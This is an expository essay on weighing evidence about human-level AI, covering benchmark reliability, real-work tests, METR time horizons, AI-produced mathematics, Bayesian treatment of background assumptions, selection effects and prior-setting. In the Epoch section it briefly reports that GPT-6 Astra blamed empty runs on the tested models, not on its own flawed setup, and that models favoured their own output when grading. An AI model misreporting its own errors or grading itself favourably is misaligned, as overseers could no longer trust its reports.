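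Their main measure is the probability that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got c of its six runs right on one version, the probability that four runs picked at random from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five right out of six, this is 5/15. One slip in six therefore cuts the score for that version to a third, and the four versions' scores are multiplied together.

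The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Their errors were concentrated on particular prompts. If the errors had been spread at random, the average would have been about 61% (0.97¹⁶). Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

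Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so these error rates are higher than people would see in everyday use. They also can't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested whether a person could get 16 in a row. Four people tried the original version of each question once. After Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, 90.8% of the remaining answers were right.

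The comparison with people is more informative about which questions were hard. Across all the questions Kelly and colleagues considered, people did best on picture questions, with 84% right, and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, with 76%. On the final set, models did worst on picture questions, with 83%, and best on mathematical and rule-following ones, with 98%. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical questions, but only from 67% to 70% for picture questions.

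This matters because people are used to judging each other by exams. A student who does well in advanced mathematics can almost certainly count mugs, so examiners don't test counting. We can infer this because we know from long experience which abilities go together in people, but the inference fails for machines. A benchmark built from hard human exams therefore covers less of what a machine needs for human-level performance than those exams cover for a person.

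The gaps can close quickly, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the stricter measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. Failing at easy questions is good evidence that today's models aren't human-level, but weak evidence about whether people can build one that is.

### Benchmarks and jobs

Another way to check whether benchmark tasks represent a wider ability is to give models real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

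Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. A person still had to find and fix the mistakes, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model can do two-thirds of an employee's job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup.

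In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first place on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

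An index averages over such differences, so it can conceal them. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone who wants to hire a programmer would need the software engineering comparison.

Epoch's tasks are also only a sample, and a different sample gives a different winner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though it describes the model as bad at software engineering. No benchmark can be a fair sample of all the work people do, because nobody has a complete list of that work with the right weight for each part.

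Changes to a benchmark can hide progress too. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The October average was 65% across five categories of work. Counting the chart task as a sixth category with full marks would have raised it to about 71%. Dropping tasks once machines can do them also moves the goal, because the remaining tasks are always ones that machines can't yet do.

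Benchmarks that keep the same projects show faster change. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web apps, and human judges decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times as many, though the agent's work still fell short on more than four-fifths of the projects. This result is stronger evidence about paid work than a high exam score, because generalizing from one freelance project to another requires far fewer assumptions.

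### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that isn't capped at 100%. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour, and usually a larger share of shorter ones.

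According to Saks, METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. When METR later made its set of tasks a third larger and retested the same models, the doubling time held and the estimates for most models became more precise. The retest is a useful check on the measurement, but it doesn't test whether the trend will continue.

The forecast depends heavily on which years are used, and recent years give a faster trend. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings, which would take a little over four years at seven months per doubling and about two and a half years at four months. Saks objects that forecasters choose the period after seeing the data, which lets them pick a result much as a company with ten versions of a model can.

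Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Its probability of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is its time horizon. With a horizon of eight hours, it would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to 73 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to seven minutes. Real failures may not follow this formula, but it shows that a model's time horizon can be much longer than the tasks it can complete reliably.

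Finally, a time horizon is only as general as the tasks used to measure it. METR uses mostly software tasks, which suit automatic scoring, so predicting from its trend when machines will manage a hospital ward requires another K. Longer horizons are also harder to measure, because somebody has to write tasks that take weeks and estimate how long people need for them.

### Tasks that machines can't do yet

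Trends have a more basic weakness when machines score close to zero. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation often works for tasks machines can already do to some extent but fails for tasks they can't do at all. Those tasks have no trend to extend, and people tend to assume that future machines will be better versions of present ones.

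Erdil gives several examples. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Within a decade, language models were doing many tasks for which nobody had written such rules. Later economists thought of AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which described the systems of the mid-2010s well but not the ones that write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

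Dreyfus warned that success at one task doesn't show that machines are on the way to others. Erdil's examples show that machines may be on the way even when they fail at a task. In March 2025, Erdil predicted that any good benchmark of remote work would make current systems look hopeless, and that a straight line through the results might put success decades or centuries away. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% fits his warning that low scores can mislead, though one benchmark can't establish how often near-zero scores rise quickly.

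For such tasks Erdil prefers to reason from the brain. With a good enough algorithm, 10²⁴ operations, the same as Cotra's lifetime anchor, should be enough to train a machine for anything a person can think. Developers already have that much computing power but lack the algorithm. Erdil assumes that the total computation needed to find it lies between what people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and the most that evolution could have used, 10⁴⁵, with each power of ten equally probable. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but then says that the real figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

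This avoids the need for a trend, but it relies on a K that is much harder to check than a benchmark score. Nobody has evidence that each power of ten is equally probable. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that a score near zero is compatible with a substantial chance of success within a few years.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. Nobody has written down the answer, so a model can't have memorized it, and a proof is right or wrong regardless of what the person who set the problem expected. Guessing gives a 25% chance on each question of a multiple-choice test with four options, but nobody arrives at a long, correct proof by guessing. A model's checked proof of an open problem is therefore very strong evidence against the hypothesis that models only repeat their training data.

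Such results still need checking. Mathematicians sometimes list a problem as open when an obscure paper already contains a solution, which the model may have found. A proof can also contain a mistake that readers miss. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Checking the others depends more on human readers.

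Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 successes mean it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone who read only the successful papers couldn't work out this rate, because the same 372 successes would be 93% of 400 problems but under 1% of 40,000.

How much the number of attempted problems matters depends on the claim. One correct proof shows that a machine can produce new mathematics, despite 3,600 failures. But deciding whether to give the machine the next open problem requires the success rate, which was 9%. That rate applies only to problems like the ones OpenAI chose, and it counts partial progress as well as full solutions. The model could probably do better with more effort, since OpenAI mostly gave it a single prompt per problem.

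The remaining assumption is that success in mathematics carries over to other work, and open problems are no better than other tests at supporting it. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the result. Erdil points out that models are easier to improve through reinforcement learning when a problem is clearly specified, because developers can reward correct answers automatically. They can't do this as easily for a research plan or a graphic, where people disagree about what counts as good. Hong and colleagues likewise found that, in Epoch's own work, models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at tasks that called for judgment.

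## Putting background assumptions into Bayes' formula

People who put evidence about human-level AI into Bayes' formula usually choose numbers for the hypothesis H and the evidence E but none for the background assumption K that connects them. With K written in, the formula is

P(H | E, K) = P(E | H, K) × P(H | K) / P(E | K)

where the comma means "and". K stands behind every bar, so the answer is the probability of H for someone who is certain of K.

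Most authors leave the background assumptions K out of the formula. Sprenger (2015) does so "for the sake of simplicity" in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*. This is harmless when K is something like "the thermometer works", but not when K is "chess requires thought". Someone who calculates P(H | E, K) and reports it as P(H | E) has treated K as certain, often without noticing.

The correction is to find the answer twice, once with K true and once with K false, and average the two:

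P(H | E) = P(H | E, K) × P(K | E) + P(H | E, not-K) × P(not-K | E)

The weights are the probabilities of K after the evidence has come in, and these can differ from what they were before.

### One benchmark, worked through

Let H be the claim that human-level AI is feasible, with a prior of 0.5. Let K be the assumption that a certain benchmark measures the ability people care about, with a probability of 0.6. H and K are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Let E be the event that a machine passes the benchmark.

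If K is true, a machine passes with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. If K is false, there is some shortcut, and a machine passes with probability 0.8 either way. (The 0.9 is generous, since people might be able to build human-level AI eventually and still have no machine that passes this year's test.) In 1,000 such situations, the cases come out like this:

| Situation | Cases | Cases where the machine passes |
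|---|---|---|
| H true, K true | 300 | 270 |
| H false, K true | 300 | 30 |
| H true, K false | 200 | 160 |
| H false, K false | 200 | 160 |

Someone who takes K for granted looks only at the 300 passes where K is true. H is true in 270 of them, so the posterior is 0.90. Someone who is unsure about K looks at all 620 passes. H is true in 430 of these, so the posterior is 0.69, and the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to about 2.3.

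K is true in only 300 of the 620 passes, so its probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.48. An easy mistake is to average the two answers with the old weights, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74. This is too high because it ignores that the pass is also evidence about the test.

A failure would have been more informative, because machines rarely fail a test that has a shortcut, so it would have suggested that the test had none. The machine fails in 380 cases, and H is true in 70 of them, so the probability of H would have dropped to 0.18. The probability of K would have risen to 0.79.

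The pass also links the soundness of the test to the feasibility of human-level AI. Before a machine has taken the test, the two are independent. After a pass, an audit that settles whether the test is sound raises the probability of H from 0.69 to 0.90 if it is, and lowers it to 0.50 if it isn't. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and its successor examined K, so they matter even to people who have no interest in software engineering.

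### When it is fair to demote a test

A pass is some evidence that the test has a shortcut, even if nobody has found one yet, because a pass had a probability of 0.8 if there was a shortcut and only 0.5 if there wasn't. This is why the probability that the test has no shortcut falls from 0.60 to 0.48. People who thought less of chess as a test after Deep Blue's win were therefore not necessarily making excuses.

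How much a pass should change one's confidence in the test depends on one's prior for H. A skeptic who gave H a probability of 0.1 would have been very surprised to see a machine pass a real test, so the probability of K falls to 0.25. An enthusiast who gave H 0.95 expected a pass anyway, so the probability of K rises slightly, to 0.62. With these likelihoods, K becomes less probable if the prior for H is below 0.875 and more probable if it is above. Two people who see the same pass can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the test was any good.

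But the same calculation that lowers the probability of K to 0.25 also doubles the probability of H, from 0.1 to 0.2. A skeptic who dismisses the test but leaves the probability of H unchanged has misapplied Bayes' formula, unless they were already certain that K was false.

A machine passing the test is also not enough reason to start strongly doubting the test. Someone who was 95% sure beforehand that it measured the ability should still be 92% sure after a pass, and should assign feasibility a probability of 0.87. They can change their mind further if they learn how the machine passed, or if somebody finds the answers in its training data.

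Finally, anyone who would trust a test less after a machine passes it has to trust it more after a machine fails it. A critic whose opinion of the test never improves after a failure isn't learning from the results.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying difficulty in 1906. Physicists who thought of light as a stream of particles had predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that the prediction had also relied on assumptions about how the particles interact with water. Foucault's result, which many people took as the end of the particle theory, therefore showed only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions was false.

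Philosophers call these extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses, and K is one. W. V. Quine later made a broader version of Duhem's point. Gershman (2019) explains that, on an influential reading of the two, nobody can determine how much a failed prediction should count against a theory and how much against its auxiliaries, so a theory can be kept whatever the result if its defenders invent new auxiliaries. Psychologists usually treat this habit as a flaw in human reasoning, but Gershman points out that it also led to the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the discrepancy was due to an error in Newton's theory.

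The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a Bayesian way of dividing the blame in 2001. Suppose H and K together predict something that doesn't happen, so they can't both be true. If H and K are independent, and the failed prediction tells us nothing else about them, then

new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(K)) / (1 − P(H) × P(K))

and the same formula with the letters swapped gives the new probability of K. For an astronomer who gave Newton's theory 0.9 and the complete list of planets 0.6, the trouble with Uranus would lower Newton's theory to 0.78 and the list to 0.13. Most of the blame falls on whichever assumption was already the weaker one. That is how astronomers in fact behaved.

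Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the condition "tells us nothing else" is much stronger than it looks. Suppose that in the benchmark example H and K together guarantee a pass, so that the 0.9 becomes 1, and that the machine fails. By Strevens's formula, the probability of K falls from 0.60 to 0.43. Counting cases shows that it actually rises to 0.77, because K is true in 270 of the 350 failures per 1,000 cases. The formula uses only the fact that H and K aren't both true. It leaves out the fact that machines seldom fail a test with a shortcut, which matters more in this example.

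Strevens's defense was that he wanted to isolate the share of the blame that comes from the refuted combination and leave aside any other effect of the evidence. That may be good enough for Uranus, but it isn't for benchmarks, because people want to know how probable a pass or a failure would be if the test were bad. Writing out all four cases is safer for benchmarks.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

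Nobody can list every assumption behind an argument, and some of the mistakes in it will be ones that its author has never thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, handle this by treating the soundness of the whole argument as one more uncertain claim. Let X be some event and A the claim that an argument about X is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

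This is the same correction as for K, with K replaced by A. An argument can only give P(X | A), because it can't fully account for the possibility that it is mistaken.

Their example is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose that one in a thousand arguments as careful as the report's has a serious flaw, and that if the report's argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

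One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

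Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model that applies the theory to a case, or the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the effect of one kind of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In arguments about AI, the weak point is more often the theory. Dani Eder, for example, did the arithmetic correctly but assumed that software would follow hardware.

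The formula limits how extreme an answer can be, because P(X) can't be lower than P(X | not-A) × P(not-A), whatever the argument concludes. Suppose someone is persuaded by a proof that human-level AI is impossible, but thinks that one in ten equally persuasive philosophical proofs is flawed. If they would have put feasibility at 60% without the proof, their estimate can't fall below 6%. An equally persuasive proof that human-level AI is feasible could raise their estimate to at most 96%.

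Philosophical arguments about AI go wrong much more often than careful physics does, so the correction matters for them even at moderate probabilities. If an argument puts the probability of feasibility at 83%, but there is a one-in-five chance that it is unsound and the reader would otherwise have said 50%, the corrected probability is only about 76%. Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, which is true for careful physics with an error rate of one in a thousand.

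P(X | not-A) causes the most trouble. The conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true, so finding a flaw returns the reader to whatever they would have thought without the argument, which need not be 50%. Ord and colleagues discuss a flawed proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Dropping the pencil is still safe, and they add that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. For human-level AI, the probability most people would give without any particular argument is well away from both 0 and 1, so the limit has some effect.

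A second argument can lower the limit if it is independent of the first. If two proofs of impossibility each had a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the reader in the example could go down to 0.6%. Two arguments that both rest on the same idea of what a computer can do are not independent.

Ord and colleagues also describe a flawed safety argument. Before an American particle collider started up, physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating a hypothetical kind of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The argument did have a flaw, because the physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five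 years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody had known that during those five years.

### Evidence that every observer would have

The same mistake could undermine one of the best-known arguments for human-level AI. The argument is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so human engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Moravec made this argument in 1976 and drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers has given a more recent version.

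Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the assumptions this argument needs. One is that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Another is that whatever is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Our own existence does not prove the first assumption, even though intelligence evolved on the only planet where we have looked.

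But suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. People on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved nearly everywhere. If the evidence is only "intelligence evolved on our planet", everyone who can ask the question has it, so on this view the likelihood ratio is 1. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody could have observed that intelligence had failed to evolve on their own planet. Moravec's birds are better evidence than his brains in this respect, because people could have existed on a planet without birds.

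Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and must judge how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. A random person is certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so finding yourself there makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Before you see your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then brings the odds back to even.

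For evolution, the two approaches give very different answers. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so the Self-Indication Assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the very hard kind. Almost no evidence from biology could overturn this. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under the same assumption, anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Because the assumption produces so much confidence from so little evidence, it may well be the kind of argument that Ord and colleagues warn about, and it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

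Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence alone doesn't settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look for facts that observers could have failed to find. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago, and both are also clever. We could have existed without any of these animals, so their abilities are evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't very hard.

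This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have needed extraordinary luck. The step from the intelligence of a crow or an elephant to that of a human could be the hard one, since no other species on Earth has taken it. Clever animals might also rely on methods that don't scale up, much as a chess program can't be extended to do a lawyer's work.

The timing of our appearance on Earth is another clue. Suppose that reaching human intelligence takes n hard steps in a row, each of which would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet like ours can support life. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that succeed, the share that finish within the first 80% of the period is therefore 0.8ⁿ. People appeared on Earth at about the 80% point. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would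 finish this early. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 steps about one in five billion. So there were probably not many hard steps, and most likely no more than one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees some six million years ago.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same timing. There is no obvious reason why the typical time to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, most civilizations would appear early, and ours didn't. It is therefore probably much longer, in which case most planets like ours never evolve intelligence. A few very hard steps would be enough to make it that long, so Carter's conclusion is compatible with the limit on the number of such steps.

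Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without destroying it. The argument's other assumption, that engineers could repeat what evolution did, has less support. To simulate a billion years of evolution, including every nervous system, in one year of running time, they would need a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could surely avoid much of evolution's waste, but the estimate of how much ranged over twenty powers of ten.

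Some conclusions hold despite selection effects. However lucky our planet was, human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible in principle. Even if evolution produces such intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an engineer doesn't need the same luck again, because human brains already exist and are available to scan. Selection effects can therefore weaken the argument from evolution, but the case for brain emulation depends on whether the problems of recording and mapping can be solved.

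### Facts that people already knew

Our own existence poses a further problem, because we knew about it long before anyone proposed a hypothesis about human-level AI. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that Bayes' formula can't handle evidence that was already known. His best example is again the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the orbit didn't quite match predictions when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity explained it. Other physicists found this very persuasive.

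According to Bayes' formula, the orbit of Mercury (E) should have given no support to Einstein's theory (H). If E is already certain, then P(E) = 1. P(E | H) is then also 1, and the formula reduces to P(H | E) = P(H). If E is only nearly certain, the support is nearly zero.

The problem arises because E has become part of the background, K. The philosopher Colin Howson therefore suggested removing E from K and asking how much learning E would then change our minds. This is easy for a tossed coin. Someone who has seen two heads and a tail doesn't use 1 as the probability of that result when working out whether the coin is fair.

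For Mercury it is harder. Glymour points out that belief in the odd orbit had grown slowly. Le Verrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century and Simon Newcomb got a larger value around 1890, both with a method that left room for a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's value by a different method in 1912. Physicists therefore didn't learn of the odd orbit at any single moment. Removing E from the background also means removing everything that implies it. Someone in 2026 who wants to forget Deep Blue's win also has to forget that a phone can beat any grandmaster, and it is unclear what a person who had forgotten that humans are intelligent would think about anything.

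Daniel Garber answered that physicists already knew the orbit in 1915 and learned that the theory predicts it. Learning this can raise the theory's probability, but it is hard to show that it must. Richard Jeffrey did so by adding the condition that a theory shouldn't become less credible when we learn that it predicts something definite about Mercury, right or wrong. Sprenger reports an odd consequence. Suppose a physicist thinks the theory is equally likely to predict the known orbit or to contradict it. Contradicting the orbit would refute the theory, so all of the theory's credibility has to come from the cases where it predicts the orbit. Jeffrey's condition then requires a correct prediction to at least double the theory's probability, which is impossible if that probability was already above one half. Sprenger also doubts the condition itself, arguing that definite predictions make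 a theory worth working on but not more likely to be true.

Others think the problem needs no new methods. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't solve it and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can. The astronomer William Jefferys goes further in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* and says Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

Howson's question is the useful one for judging evidence about AI, despite its difficulties. In the benchmark example, somebody who hears about the test only after a machine has passed it should still end up at 0.69. The numbers 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 describe how often machines would pass in various circumstances, and they don't change when the result comes in. But people become less able to judge them honestly, because a pass then looks inevitable. Forecasts written down beforehand, such as the superforecasters'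 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad, are valuable because they record a probability that nobody can reconstruct later.

A hypothesis made up to fit the evidence needs different treatment. Sprenger says that old evidence seems to support a theory at least if its author arrived at the theory on independent grounds. Suppose someone notices which of ten lines of AI research has done best, and then hypothesizes that this line will lead to human-level AI. The hypothesis fits the record perfectly, but its author would have chosen a different one if another line had done best. A fair prior, chosen as if the record were unknown, might be a tenth of the author's current confidence. Bayes' formula still applies, but the evidence has already shaped the choice of hypothesis, so counting it again at full strength would count it twice.

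### Doing it in practice

The calculation starts with a definite piece of evidence and a list of everything that has to be true for it to bear on the claim. Writing the list is the hardest part, and the whole calculation takes an afternoon at most. Each assumption on the list gets a probability. Working out the answer with each assumption false in turn then shows which one matters.

Suppose the benchmark example, still with a prior of 0.5, has four ways for the test to mislead instead of a single K. For simplicity, at most one of them happens, and there is a 60% chance that none does. If the ability doesn't carry over to other work, a machine passes with probability 0.8 whether or not H is true. If the answers were in the training data, it passes with probability 0.95 either way. If the developers reported the best of many tries, the probabilities are 0.95 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false.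 If the scoring rejects a lot of correct work, they are 0.5 and 0.05. All these numbers are invented to show how the answer depends on them.

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | P(H) after a pass, if it is false | P(H) after a pass, if it is certainly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability carries over to other work | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The answers were not in the training data | 10% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
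| The result is typical, not the best of many | 5% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The scoring accepts correct work | 5% | 0.91 | 0.72 |

With all four uncertain, the answer is 0.72. Someone who took all four for granted would have said 0.90.

Two of the assumptions would each wipe out the evidence if false, but checking that the ability carries over is more useful than ruling out leaked answers. The first check could raise the probability to 0.80 and the second only to 0.76, because people in this example started with more doubt about whether the ability carries over. Whether the result was typical hardly matters here. Unfairly strict scoring would even make the pass more impressive, so a critic who complains about it strengthens the opposing case.

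It is most useful to publish the estimate together with the assumption that changes it most, as in "72%, but 50% if success on this test doesn't carry over to other work". Readers who disagree then know which assumption to dispute, and researchers know what to measure next. In this case that would be the machine's performance on other kinds of work, because a second benchmark that relies on the same assumption wouldn't reduce the main doubt.

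The list will still be incomplete, so it should have one more line for whatever its author hasn't thought of. If that line gets a probability of 10%, and a mistake there would return the answer to 0.5, 0.72 falls to about 0.70. The change is small because 0.72 was already fairly close to 0.5. If the list had produced 0.999, the same line would have lowered it to 0.95.

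## Choosing a starting probability and combining several indicators

The benchmark example used a prior of 0.5 throughout, and the only justification for that value is that it keeps the arithmetic easy. A prior shouldn't already reflect faster chips or higher test scores, because updating on those indicators would then count them twice.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to set a prior from very little information. Davidson asks how probable artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort researchers put in each year and that they haven't yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

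### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises in a row don't justify certainty, even though the observed frequency is 100%. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and took every value of that chance from 0 to 1 to be equally probable beforehand. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is the frequency we would get by adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

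For AGI, each year counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After the 64 years to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 probability of success in the next year. The probability that the next 16 years all fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. This is too optimistic, since ambitious projects almost never succeed that fast. Sixty-four years without success reduce this optimism but don't remove it, so 20% is too high for someone who knows only what Davidson's isolated person knows. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

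### A lower first guess

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. Call it 1/m. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (m + n/v)

The number v sets how firmly one holds the first guess. If m is 100 and v is 1, a hundred failures halve the chance, to 1/200. With v at 10 they barely change it (1/110), and with v at 0.1 they cut it to 1/1100. Davidson finds both of these reactions unreasonable and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the probability of success within the next k trials is

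k / (m + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2, which gives 16/81 again. Davidson's best guess for m is 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

To choose m, Davidson looked at how long other hard projects took. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build and succeeded in building took a median of 75 years. A list of successes makes such projects look easier than they are. To allow for this, Davidson gave AGI a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being proved in a given year. The data on conjectures are the best, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. Inventions that transform work and society are too rare to justify a first-trial probability above about 1/130.

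Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from the resulting numbers by a factor of three or more. Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1000 to 1/100.

### How far the choices move the answer

The start date also matters because it determines how many failures there have been. Davidson tried several, including about 2000, by which time people could afford a computer with roughly the brain's processing power, and around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to avoid work. The table gives the probability of AGI by 2036 with calendar years as trials.

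| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

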